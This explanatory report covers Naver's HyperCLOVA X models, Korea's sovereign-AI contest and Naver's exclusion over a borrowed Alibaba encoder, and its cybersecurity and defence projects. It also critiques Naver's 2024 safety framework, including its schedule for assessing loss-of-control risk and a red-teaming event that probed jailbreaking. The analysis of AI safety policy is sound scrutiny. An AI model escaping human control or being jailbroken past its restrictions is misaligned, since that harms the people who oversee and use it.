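# Naver: HyperCLOVA X, sovereign AI and its safety commitments

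## Naver and its HyperCLOVA X models

Naver is a South Korean internet company that runs the country's largest web portal. Since 2023 it has developed HyperCLOVA X, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions, translate and write. Naver uses the models in its own search and shopping services. It also sells them to companies and public bodies as sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, data and computers are under the control of the country that uses them. In May 2024 Naver was one of 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul, and it has since published two versions of a safety framework.

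### The company

Search advertising and online shopping bring in most of Naver's revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 10.7% from a year earlier to 3.47 trillion won, according to 박 (2026) in *네이버, ‘실행’하는 AI 에이전트로 승부수…AI 팩토리 수익화 속도*, published by the technology site ZDNet Korea. The segment that includes advertising and shopping brought in 1.95 trillion won, and payments and other financial services brought in 488 billion. The remaining 1.04 trillion came from the segment Naver calls "global challenge", which includes second-hand marketplaces abroad, such as Poshmark and Wallapop, and sales to business customers. Operating profit fell 20.9% to 451 billion won because Naver spent more on AI infrastructure and content.

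Two parts of the group work on AI. The AI Lab, inside the parent company, does long-term research and publishes papers. Naver Cloud, a subsidiary, developed HyperCLOVA X, and it also develops and sells models for particular industries. 이 (2026), in *'독자 AI' 다음 수는?*, says the lab is currently interested in world models, which generate a realistic environment that responds to actions, so that a robot or a self-driving car can predict what will happen around it. The lab and researchers from two Korean universities have built one from Seoul road data.

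Naver is also starting to rent out computing power. It plans to open a 55-megawatt AI data centre in the first half of 2027 and to reach 200 megawatts in 2028, with technology from the American chipmaker Nvidia and capital from the investment firm Brookfield. The first customer, an American company that runs AI models for others, has signed a contract worth about 2 trillion won. In November, 박 (2026) reported in *네이버 "55MW 규모 AI 팩토리, 내년 상반기 상용화…물류 자회사 설립도"* that Nvidia had completed its purchase of new Naver shares for about 1.3 trillion won.

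### From HyperCLOVA to HyperCLOVA X

Naver announced HyperCLOVA, the first model of the line, in May 2021 and gave its size as 204 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual rough measure of its size. OpenAI's GPT-3, which HyperCLOVA followed, had 175 billion. Boseop Kim and colleagues described a smaller version with 82 billion parameters in *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), a paper for EMNLP, one of the main conferences on language processing.

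In the paper, Kim and colleagues tested whether the methods behind GPT-3 would work for Korean, which GPT-3 had hardly been trained on, since about 93% of the words in its training text were English. They trained a series of models of increasing size on a mainly Korean collection of about 560 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then gave the models Korean tasks, such as judging film reviews and answering questions about a passage, with a few worked examples in the prompt and no further training. The methods worked for Korean too. The researchers also changed how the model splits text into tokens. Korean attaches particles and endings to its words, and splitting the words where these attach gave better results on most of the tasks than the standard method did.

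Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and regulators and researchers often treat it as a stand-in for ability. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, one pass of the 82-billion-parameter model over the whole collection would take about 2.8 × 10²³ operations, close to the 3.1 × 10²³ that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. So in 2021 Naver was working at roughly the scale of GPT-3, about a year after OpenAI.

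HyperCLOVA X replaced HyperCLOVA in August 2023, and Naver has disclosed less about it. The *HyperCLOVA X Technical Report* (2024) describes a larger and a smaller version but gives no parameter count for either, so outsiders cannot work out the training compute as they can for the 2021 model. Naver trained both on a balanced mix of Korean, English and program code, and then on human-written or human-rated examples of how to follow instructions. It moved away from mostly Korean text because business customers want a model that can also program and read English. On Naver's own tests, the models were strong in Korean and competitive in English, mathematics and coding. The report also includes results on harmful output.

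In August 2024 NAVER (2024) called HyperCLOVA X "a frontier AI model" and only the third "hyper-scale" generative model in the world. Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI of its time. The count of three fits the 2021 HyperCLOVA much better than HyperCLOVA X, because many companies had trained models of that size by 2024. Being the third to reach that scale is also weak evidence that the model was among the most capable at the time.

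### The open and reasoning models of 2025

In April 2025 Naver began to release small models under the name HyperCLOVA X SEED, starting with three of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The models are open-weight, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own machines, and Naver can no longer withdraw them or monitor how people use them. Models this small need little computing power and suit narrow tasks. Naver later released larger ones, up to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at the end of the year.

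HyperCLOVA X THINK, described in the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), was Naver's first reasoning model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Naver trained it on roughly 6 trillion tokens of Korean and English, more than ten times the size of the 2021 collection, and added Korean text generated by other models, presumably because good Korean text is scarce at that scale. Naver then used reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can verify, which strengthens whatever led to a correct result. Users can ask for the full reasoning or only a short answer.

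Naver found THINK competitive with models of similar size on Korean exams and language tests, with substantially less training compute. A version that reads images equalled or beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on science and mathematics questions from the Korean university entrance exam. Naver made these measurements itself, on tests that favour a model specialised in Korean, and GPT-4.1 is now several generations old.

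### The models of 2026

Most of Naver's releases so far in 2026 are specialised. In June Naver Cloud presented HyperCLOVA X SEED 4B, a light model that handles video, speech and documents together. It is meant for drones, tactical vehicles and other equipment with little onboard computing power. *국방 AX 힘 싣는 네이버클라우드…"2030년 전군 AI 에이전트 확산"* (한, 2026) connects the model with a plan to spread AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer, throughout the armed forces by 2030. In the same month Naver added a search model derived from HyperCLOVA X, with a size and structure chosen for speed, to its main consumer service.

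In September, the government picked Naver Cloud to lead a much larger project, the development of a model for cybersecurity. According to *네이버클라우드, 정부 보안 특화 AI 사업자 선정…공격·방어 '투트랙' 개발* (김, 2026), the model will have roughly 700 billion parameters and build on both HyperCLOVA X and EXAONE, the model family of its Korean rival LG AI Research. The plan calls for one model for attack and one for defence, with trials at critical national facilities and industrial sites.

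현 (2026), in *[단독]네이버 차세대 AI 모델, '사용량 1위' 中 넘어 글로벌 주도권 잡는다*, reported on 22 June that Naver Cloud was developing the next general-purpose HyperCLOVA X, with 500 billion parameters, to compete with Chinese models in the second half of the year. Its selling point is to be its performance relative to its price per token. Many customers now choose a model on this price, because agents can work for hours and use tokens throughout. The Chinese model then in the lead, DeepSeek's V4 Flash, has 284 billion parameters. Naver's model would be nearly twice as large, so Naver would have to cut costs elsewhere, for example with a design that uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token.

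It does not seem to be out yet. On 30 October a Naver official told ZDNet Korea that the company was still developing the existing model and increasing its number of parameters, and Naver had not announced a release by early December.

Naver says it built its main models from scratch with its own technology, but it is becoming harder to say how much that description covers. At an Nvidia event in Seoul in November 2026, an Nvidia vice president said that Naver Cloud was using the techniques, software and datasets of Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, and combining them with Korean and company data. 권 (2026) explains in *엔비디아 부사장 "네이버와 한국 특화 AI 개발"…네모트론 협력 확대* that Naver Cloud applies Nemotron's training methods to HyperCLOVA X and belongs to a coalition whose members share training data, practice tasks and environments for reinforcement learning. A model can use all of this and still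 start from parameters that Naver trained itself. But Nvidia then supplies some of the training methods and data as well as the chips, which matters for the argument about sovereign AI.

### The training data and the dispute over it

Kim and colleagues published a breakdown of the 2021 collection, which shows how much text a portal has available for training. Of about 562 billion tokens, 274 billion came from blogs, 83 billion from online communities, 74 billion (about 13%) from news, 41 billion from comments and 27 billion from a question-and-answer site. English and Japanese Wikipedia together supplied 5 billion. For HyperCLOVA X, only the mix by language is public.

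The three national terrestrial broadcasters, KBS, MBC and SBS, sued Naver in January 2025 for using their news to train AI without permission. 이 (2026), in *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고*, reported for Asia News Agency that the Seoul Central District Court closed the hearings on 1 December 2026 and will rule on 4 February 2027. The broadcasters put their loss at 41 to 47.7 billion won, based on the cost of producing news and a published method for pricing its use by AI. Naver's defence rests at least partly on its terms of service and on fair use. The court must also decide whether news items count as protected works and whether Naver broke the law on unfair competition. The newspapers' association complained about Naver separately, to the Fair Trade Commission, in April 2025. The February judgment will be the first in South Korea on whether an AI company may train on a news organisation's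 work. The damages sought are small beside Naver's quarterly profit, but Korean text is its main advantage over foreign developers, and a defeat would invite claims from others who wrote that text.

### Where people use the models

Most Koreans who come across Naver's AI do so in its search engine. AI Briefing adds a generated summary to the search results. AI Tab is a separate conversation mode that users open from a button in the search box on Naver's front page. There they can ask follow-up questions, look for products and places, and then buy or book. AI Tab can also draw on their Naver records, for example to list their recent purchases. 주 (2026), in *AI탭 꺼낸 네이버, '실행형 AI 검색' 본격화..."다음은 멀티모달"*, reported a plan to combine both services with Naver's image search within 2026.

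Naver opened AI Tab to paying members on 27 April 2026 and to everyone in late June. On 15 July it announced that the service had passed 10 million users. That count starts with the April test version, as 유 (2026) explains in *네이버 'AI탭', 흥행가도···이용자 1000만명 돌파*, although some coverage says the service reached 10 million in three weeks. The figure is a running total, so it does not show how many people come back. Naver's later figures give growth without the underlying totals. Users were asking seven times as many questions a day as in the test phase, when only members had access, according to 정 (2026), in *"이 아파트 실거주 후기는"⋯네이버 대화형 검색 AI탭, 맞춤 정보 고도화*. In November, about 30% more people went straight to AI Tab from the front page than in October, according to 정 (2026), in *네이버 대화형 검색 'AI탭' 찾는 이용자 늘어⋯음성으로 질문·요청도 가능*.

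The shopping agent, which recommends products and helps users buy them, launched fully at about the same time as AI Tab, according to 서울신문's *네이버 ‘쇼핑 추천’ vs 다음 ‘검색 요약’… 국내 포털 AI 전면전* (2026). In June, Naver's shopping app was well ahead of its competitor Coupang in new installations but still far behind in total users, according to 메트로신문's *네이버 AI 쇼핑앱, 신규 설치 1위 굳혔다…쿠팡과 이용자 격차도 소폭 축소* (2026).

By the end of 2026, Naver wants to add a personal agent app that can search, book and buy for users. Its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said in November that users would make payments and confirm bookings themselves, and that the agent would ask before sending an email. The app will use both Naver's models and outside ones, depending on the role, and a Naver model will handle the conversation with the user.

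### Standing among rivals

The 500-billion-parameter model cannot be ranked until Naver releases it. Meanwhile, other Korean developers have built larger models. LG AI Research released K-EXAONE 2.0, an open-weight model with 750 billion parameters, on 31 July 2026. 권 and 서 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*, report that in LG's own testing it averaged 70.1 points over 24 tests, against 63.3 for its predecessor, and did better on long documents than GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Two smaller Korean firms, Upstage and Motif Technologies, also showed new models in July, and 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 업스테이지 '솔라 오픈 2' 출격…독파모 2라운드 승부수*, places Motif's among the best open models in the world. All three companies were then competing in the government's contest for a national model.

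OpenRouter, a platform through which developers reach models from many companies, publishes how many tokens each model processes in a week, which gives some idea of how Korean models compare with foreign ones in use. On 22 June 2026, 현 found six Chinese models in the top ten, with DeepSeek's V4 Flash first, along with three versions of Claude, from the American company Anthropic, and no Korean models. The ranking reflects price and availability on one platform at least as much as ability, so it is better evidence of how few developers outside Korea choose Korean models than of how capable HyperCLOVA X is.

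## Sovereign AI and the government's contest for a national model

Naver gives several reasons why South Korea should have its own AI. A system can serve one of them but not another, so they need to be considered separately.

One reason is language. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the technical report on Naver's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, says demand is growing for models that deeply understand Korean language and culture. Naver Cloud wants a model that "intrinsically reflects a Korean-centric perspective". The report implies that foreign models do this less well.

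Another reason is control over data. Futurium's *HyperCLOVA X*, an article on a European Commission website that presents Naver's model as a leader in AI sovereignty, argues that most countries have no alternative to the large foreign companies and worry about leaks and where those companies store their data. Yu Kyung-bum, who runs Naver Cloud's defence business, went further in a talk to military officials in September 2026, calling sovereignty in defence a condition of survival (최, 2026, *왜 네이버가 국방에?*).

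Naver also argues that dependence on foreign suppliers is a security risk. In an interview with 장 (2026), *2000억 투입한 네이버, '보파모'로 사업보국 실현*, two other Naver Cloud executives, Kim Jin-hwi (security) and Sung Nak-ho (AI technology), argued that the country needs a model it can use in a national crisis without relying on foreign ones. A foreign company could withdraw its service, or its government could order it to.

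Data can stay in Korea without a Korean model if a Korean company runs a foreign one in a Korean data centre. Naver Cloud itself sells this arrangement to Korean manufacturers, who can use AI from the French company Mistral "without exporting their data", according to Mistral AI's *NAVER Cloud*. If the foreign model is also open-weight, nobody abroad can switch it off, which answers much of the worry about foreign suppliers. The remaining reasons to train a model in Korea are language and the ability to build the next model without foreign help.

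### How well foreign models handle Korean

Naver Cloud's researchers compared the 32-billion-parameter model with three open models of similar size: LG AI Research's EXAONE 4.0 and two Chinese models, InternVL3.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. These are the results on the main Korean text tests, in points out of 100.

| Test | Subject | HyperCLOVA X 32B Think | EXAONE 4.0 | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
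| KMMLU | Professional knowledge | 71.3 | 75.2 | 47.4 (72.1) | 61.2 |
| KoBALT | Grammar and meaning | 50.6 | 48.3 | 21.1 (39.1) | 31.9 |
| CLIcK | Culture and common sense | 75.2 | 73.1 | 62.4 (72.3) | 62.7 |
| HAE-RAE | Culture and vocabulary | 87.4 | 64.3 | 51.5 (72.9) | 43.0 |

The brackets show a second, higher score for Qwen3-VL. Naver's software extracted each answer and marked the response wrong if it found none, so the lower scores may partly reflect how Qwen formats its answers. On the higher scores, Qwen is slightly ahead in professional knowledge and only three points behind on CLIcK. Naver still leads by more than 11 points on KoBALT and more than 14 on HAE-RAE. On Korean tests with images, Naver is just ahead on school exams, while Qwen does better on everyday pictures and on documents and charts.

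Naver's model leads Chinese models of the same size in Korean grammar and cultural knowledge. That lead isn't enough to make the case for sovereign AI, because many Korean customers would otherwise choose a leading American model, and Naver left those models out of its Korean tests. It compared its model with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 only on English tests of customer-service agents, where GPT-5.1 did better in five of the six comparisons. In its published results for the earlier THINK model (NAVER, 2025), Naver also compared it only with open models from Alibaba and LG.

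Naver may have a firmer advantage in cost. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, averages 2.15 Korean characters per token, against 1.56 for an OpenAI tokenizer from 2022, so the same Korean text takes about 27% fewer tokens. The gap with current foreign models is probably smaller, since the OpenAI tokenizer is old.

### The contest and its rules

In 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT started the "independent AI foundation model" project, a contest to develop national foundation models, which are general models that others can adapt to many tasks. It aimed to reduce South Korea's technological, cultural, economic and security dependence on global models, according to MLex's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage advance in South Korea's 'independent AI'* (2026). The ministry chose five teams from 15 applicants, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and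 NC AI, as Inven Global reported in *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The state gave the teams data and access to leased GPUs, the chips used to train AI. It planned to drop one team in the first round, narrow the field to two by the end of 2026 and continue its support through 2027.

The ministry is also distributing 13,000 GPUs, bought for about 1.46 trillion won, among Naver Cloud and two other companies, according to the OECD's *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026).

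For the first round, the ministry gave 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgement and 25 for user judgement, DigitalToday reported. Of the benchmark points, 20 came from 13 tests common to all the teams. Another 10 came from a Korean set that included reliability and safety checks made with the country's AI Safety Institute. The last 10 came from five tests comparing each team's model with a foreign model the team had set as its target. Ten outside experts studied the technical reports and training logs, and 49 users, including heads of AI start-ups, tried websites built on the models.

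Models also had to be independent, however many points they scored. Under the project notice, a model counted as independent only if a Korean team had done all the work from design through pre-training, which excluded fine-tuned versions of foreign models. Teams could use open-source work, but they had to initialise the weights, meaning they had to reset the parameters to starting values and train the model themselves. The ministry also wanted each team to be able to keep developing its model in any situation, free of outside control, and to credit the work it had drawn on.

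Naver Cloud entered two open-weight models, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and the smaller HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni, which takes in and produces text, images and sound. NAVER (2025) announced both on 29 December.

### The encoder from Alibaba

A language model works on a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. To make it handle images, developers add a vision encoder, a separate network that turns a picture into vectors. Naver used the encoder from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains how that model works. The encoder produces vectors for small patches of the image, a connecting network adapts them, and the language model processes them like text tokens. Alibaba first trained the encoder to match pictures with descriptions, then trained the whole system to answer questions about images.

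A published design specifies how many layers such an encoder has and how they connect. A developer that builds from the design starts with random parameters and still has to collect the images, pay for the computing and get the training to work. That work produces the trained weights, so a developer that copies them gets a working encoder without showing that it can make one.

On 6 January 2026 Korean media reported that the encoder weights in Naver's model closely matched those in Alibaba's, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*. The two sets of weights had high cosine similarity and high Pearson correlation, which measure how closely one list of numbers follows another. Two networks trained separately from random starting points would show almost no such match, even with the same design, so a high value means that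 one set of weights came from the other.

Naver did not dispute where the encoder came from. It said it had considered how to optimise the whole system, and that people should distinguish the encoder from the parts it had developed independently. The next day a representative called the encoder "a kind of tool" that Naver could later replace with its own, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*.

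The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud on 15 January 2026. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said at the briefing that Naver's own technical report showed it had used existing weights "as-is" for its video and audio encoders, according to the translation in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project as Naver Cloud Fails* (2026). Ryu said that using outside encoders was common, but that Naver had kept these frozen, so training did not change them. The ministry also eliminated NC AI, after a low benchmark score. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7. Naver was among the top four on points, so it would have advanced if the ministry had dropped only the weakest team as planned.

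Naver's published reports only partly match Ryu's account. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* says the vision encoder stayed unfrozen throughout training so that it could learn Korean landmarks and dense Korean text. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) makes the same general claim about the smaller model's vision encoder, but describes its audio encoder as pretrained and frozen throughout. The ministry was therefore right about the audio encoder, but "frozen" seems to be wrong for the vision encoder, unless the evaluators had a different version of the report. This would not have helped Naver's case, because further training of copied weights does not meet a rule that requires starting afresh. In one early stage, the researchers froze the smaller model's vision encoder and trained only its connection to the language model, which makes sense only if the encoder already worked.

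### Whether the ruling was fair

The case for the ruling is that Naver broke a condition in the notice. Ryu said that the ministry had explained the condition with examples at information sessions and that, as far as Ryu knew, Naver had not asked about encoders beforehand. Naver later told the ministry that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played a small part, but by then the evaluation was under way. The ministry also found no comparable fault in the other teams. It treated complaints about Upstage and SK Telecom as failures to give credit.

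But the penalty was arguably out of proportion. Naver itself trained the language model, which was by far the larger part. Ryu accepted that the open-source components raised no licensing problem, and a foreign supplier cannot remotely disable weights that Naver has already downloaded. The standard was also less clear than the ministry suggested, since the ministry promised more detailed guidelines afterwards and considered awarding points by degree (The Asia Business Daily, *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation*, 2026).

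Independence is hard to define precisely. Naver's researchers fine-tuned a small Alibaba model to grade the quality of documents, which helped them choose Korean text for the larger model. The grading influenced what HyperCLOVA X learned, although the product contains none of the grader's weights. The ministry's stated reasons covered only the encoders.

The ministry was right under the wording of the rule, but a graded score would have suited a model that was mostly Naver's own work better than exclusion did. In June 2026, NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) presented the company's own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP. This supports Naver's claim that it could replace Alibaba's encoder, but it came five months too late for the contest.

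The ministry invited the eliminated teams to compete for an extra place. Within days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the internet company Kakao said they were not considering it, according to Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026). Motif took the place but was eliminated in August, when LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced (안, 2026, *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지*). By late September, Korean media reported that the government might not hold a third round. Ryu acknowledged disagreement about the project's direction and said officials were still working out the following year's plans (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 방향 여러 의견 있어"*).

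### The partnership with Nvidia

In June 2026, less than five months after its elimination, Naver announced that it would use the American company Nvidia's Nemotron models and development tools to improve HyperCLOVA X, and that the two companies would jointly research every stage of training. Naver also plans to use Cosmos, Nvidia's world model, to simulate cities and robots' workplaces. An unnamed person in the Korean AI industry told ZDNet Korea that the partnership could weaken Naver's ability to build models independently, and asked who would own the weights if Naver used Nvidia's models in its training.

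Nvidia said in November that Naver Cloud helps develop Nemotron as well as using its methods and data, and that the two companies are jointly studying how to run models efficiently, as 권 reported. The contest's rule would probably allow Naver to borrow Nemotron's methods but not to start HyperCLOVA X from its weights.

### The cybersecurity model

Naver Cloud's group won the government's cybersecurity project on 3 September 2026, ahead of one led by SK Telecom. The state will lend the winners up to 256 Nvidia B200 GPUs for ten months, according to The Korea Herald's *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project* (2026). Naver is contributing 4,000 GPUs of its own, worth about 200 billion won. Sung and Kim told 장 that Naver will train its model from scratch, without any existing checkpoint (a saved set of weights), a promise it had an obvious reason to make after January.

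LG AI Research's model is meant to find weaknesses and work out how to exploit them, while Naver's is meant to detect and block the attacks. Both should improve as they repeat the exercise. The group has about 830 terabytes of raw security data and considers 700 of them possible training material. It also wants records of how human experts solved problems, including their failed attempts, because these are hard to find online. By the government's interim review in February 2027, Naver plans to have a model with about 300 billion parameters, less than half the final planned size. Sung is willing to give up some general ability in science and mathematics for better results in security.

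The group intends to release its models as open source, according to Financial News' *NAVER Cloud Begins Developing Two 700B-Class Cybersecurity-Specialized AI Models* (2026). If that includes the attack model in full, attackers will be able to download it too.

### The defence business

Naver Cloud set up its first unit devoted to military work in June 2026. *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector* (Lee, 2026) reported that the company wants to link central military data centres with small ones at bases, on ships and in mobile command posts, so that AI keeps working when the network fails. Naver Cloud's engineers would work alongside the troops, as engineers from the American company Palantir do.

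To handle secret data, Yu plans for Naver to first train a "half-finished" model on public and unclassified military data. Naver's engineers would then take the model inside the closed military network and complete it with classified data. Yu wants to begin with logistics, education and administration, where results are easier to measure. Yu also wants to sell the service by subscription so that Naver can keep improving the models.

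Most of this is still in development. Naver Cloud supplies the AI model and the cloud and data platform for a command-and-control project led by Hanwha Systems, and is working on a defence model with the aircraft maker Korea Aerospace Industries (남, *독파모 그 후…네이버·NC AI·모티프, 각자의 길에서 도약한다*, 2026). It has also agreed to develop battlefield systems with a research centre at Korea University (OECD, *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems*, 2026). In September Sung showed a simulation of AI steering a drone and said tests on real aircraft were going well, but did not name the aircraft or say who was running the tests.

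### Which parts are Korean

The projects differ in how much of each system South Korea controls.

| Project | Chips | Weights | Data | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA X with Nemotron | Nvidia | Naver's, if it starts from its own parameters | Naver's and Nvidia's | Naver |
| Cybersecurity model | Nvidia, at least in part | Naver's and LG's | Largely from Korean organisations | Korean organisations |
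| Defence models | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia | Naver's | Public and military | Naver and the armed forces |
| Mistral for factories | Undisclosed, probably Nvidia | Mistral's | The manufacturers' | Naver Cloud |

Korea has the most control over operating AI and the least over the supply of chips. Naver Cloud has secured 60,000 Nvidia GPUs for delivery in stages from 2026, according to BizHankook's *The Core is the Value Created by Technology*. If the United States restricted exports, chips already in Korean data centres would keep working, so existing services could continue, but training much larger models would become harder. Naver's security argument is therefore stronger for running AI than for developing it.

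### Projects abroad

Naver also offers sovereign AI to other countries, though so far it has mostly signed agreements. In 2024 it signed a memorandum covering an Arabic language model with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority. An earlier Saudi contract, for detailed digital models of five cities, is a firmer commitment but concerns mapping and planning. In Japan, Naver Cloud agreed in 2025 with the city of Izumo to try out CareCall, an AI service that telephones older people to check on them. None of these agreements has put a national language model into use.

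## The 2024 safety framework and how outsiders assessed it

Naver also presents safety as a reason for countries to have their own models. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, its founder, Lee Hae-jin, said that a search engine lets people choose among many results, while an AI model gives them a single answer. He concluded that safer AI needs a variety of models that respect the culture and values of each region, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Lee Hae-jin "AI Safety Guidelines to be Released in June"*.

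### What Naver promised in Seoul

At the summit Naver signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul Commitments. Each of the 16 signatories promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits the companies to:

- assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training
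- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explain how they chose them
- describe the safeguards that will keep risks below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights
- not develop or deploy a model at all, in the extreme case, if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds
- tell the public how they are carrying this out, and what part outsiders play in it.

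A company can define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by an estimate of risk or in some other way, but it must be possible to check whether a model has crossed one.

Naver published its framework on 17 June 2024, 27 days after the summit and almost eight months before the deadline. Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* called it the first attempt of its kind in South Korea.

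The PDF now on Naver's website, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024), gives the June date but lists Naver's AI Safety Center as the document's manager. Naver set up that centre only in March 2026, according to the framework's successor, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), so someone must have edited the PDF since then. The edit does not seem to have changed the substance, because the rules for assessing risk and the description of who decides match the version that NAVER (2024) posted on its blog on 7 August 2024. The PDF ends with extra pages about future plans, but these probably come from the Korean original, since they overlap with the June 2024 press release and one still has a Korean heading.

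### The timetable for loss of control

Naver divides severe risks into loss of control and misuse, and has a separate tool for each. It defines loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species" and distinguishes this from the effects of today's automation.

Naver's tool for this risk, the "risk assessment scale", mostly sets how often AI systems are evaluated. It sorts AI into three levels. "Hyperscale" AI has no evaluation cycle. Frontier AI, which Naver defines as the most capable systems that exist now or will exist in the next few years, is due for assessment every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Naver will decide on a cycle for "future" AI once it knows what such systems can do. Naver says training compute can indicate performance, because larger systems usually perform better.

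Suppose Naver assesses a frontier model on 1 March and finishes a successor on 1 April with six times the training compute. Under the usual rule of thumb for compute, Naver could do this by making the model and its training text each about 2.45 times larger. Starting from the 82-billion-parameter model of 2021, that would mean roughly 200 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. If Naver uses compute as its measure, it has to assess the successor at once, two months before the regular date of 1 June.

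The framework names no test or unit for measuring a sixfold rise, so two employees could apply the rule to the same model and reach different answers. A sixfold rise is hard to define using test results. Naver's 32-billion-parameter model already scores 71.3 out of 100 on KMMLU, and no model can score six times that. If Naver counted errors instead, a successor would need about 95 points to make one-sixth as many.

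Compute is easier to count, but it doesn't reflect improvements from better methods. Naver's own results for THINK suggest that a developer can get a stronger model from the same compute by choosing better data or a better design. Such a gain would not trigger an early assessment. The regular assessment would still follow within three months, but Naver could release the model before then because the schedule is not tied to release dates.

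A bigger gap is that Naver does not explain what an assessment involves. The stated aim is to see whether the risk of loss of control rises as AI systems advance, but Naver does not say how it would measure that risk. A correlation also would not show whether a model is safe, because the risk could rise with ability and still be negligible, or stay level but be too high. Naver also does not say which result would count as a failure or what it would do after one.

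The timetable also depends on how Naver classifies its own models. Naver called HyperCLOVA X a frontier model in August 2024, so the three-month cycle should apply. If the model were classified only as hyperscale, Naver would never have to assess it for loss of control.

### The matrix for misuse

Naver defines misuse as using an AI system to develop biochemical weapons or in other ways that go against its original purpose. For this risk, Naver asks whether a system's purpose is general or special and whether its need for safety guardrails is low or high, which gives four possible outcomes.

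| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy, then monitor | Withhold until Naver has taken additional safety measures |
| Special purpose | Open only to authorised users | Do not deploy |

Suppose Naver builds a special-purpose model to help drug companies with biochemistry. If the model can only predict the properties of known medicines, the need for guardrails is presumably low, and Naver would open it to authorised users such as qualified chemists. If it can also design nerve agents, the need is high and Naver would not deploy it. Naver would release a general chatbot with the same knowledge of nerve agents, but only after adding guardrails that block questions about them.

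It is unclear whether "do not deploy" is permanent. Elsewhere in the framework, Naver says it will deploy systems that need guardrails once it has sufficiently reduced the risks. Naver's press release of 17 June 2024 applies this to every system that needs extensive safety measures, "regardless of their intended use". On that reading, the two outcomes in the right-hand column are the same, and Naver does not permanently rule out deploying any system.

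Read strictly, though, the 2024 matrix would rule out a lot, including the attack model planned for the government's cybersecurity project. That model has a special purpose and clearly needs guardrails, so the matrix would have kept it even from the defenders it is meant to help. Naver replaced the matrix two months before it won the project.

Naver does not define a low or a high need for guardrails. Its teams are supposed to identify risks and calculate their probability throughout a system's life, but the framework sets no probability threshold between low and high. It also has no rule for open-weight models. Naver cannot monitor these models after release or limit them to authorised users, so two of the framework's four outcomes are impossible for open-weight models.

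### Who decides, and who tests

The Future AI Center brings together teams from across the company to discuss the risks. A risk management working group chooses which issues go to the board, and the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision.

Naver cites research with Korean universities, user feedback and a public red-teaming event in April 2024 as examples of outside involvement. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model produce harmful output. Participants looked for problems in seven areas: human rights violations, disinformation, inconsistency, cyberattacks, discrimination, illegal content and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions). Naver also bases its guardrails partly on its own Korean datasets about social bias. These are reasonable tests for a consumer chatbot, but none directly addresses loss of control or biochemical weapons,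 the dangers the framework names.

### METR's comparison of twelve companies

METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, proposed policies of this kind in 2023. In December 2025 it compared the twelve that companies had published by then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine common elements and records which companies have each one. Naver has five:

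- safeguards for deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- a timetable for evaluations
- accountability
- a plan to update the policy.

Naver's framework has five of the nine elements. It lacks capability thresholds, security for model weights, conditions for halting development, and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have all nine elements. Nvidia also has five, and the Canadian developer Cohere has four.

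A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI has one for models that could help people with only basic technical training make known biological or chemical threats. Once a model reaches it, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk before deploying the model. Naver's testers have no comparable description of what to look for, although OpenAI's still leaves room for argument about what counts as help.

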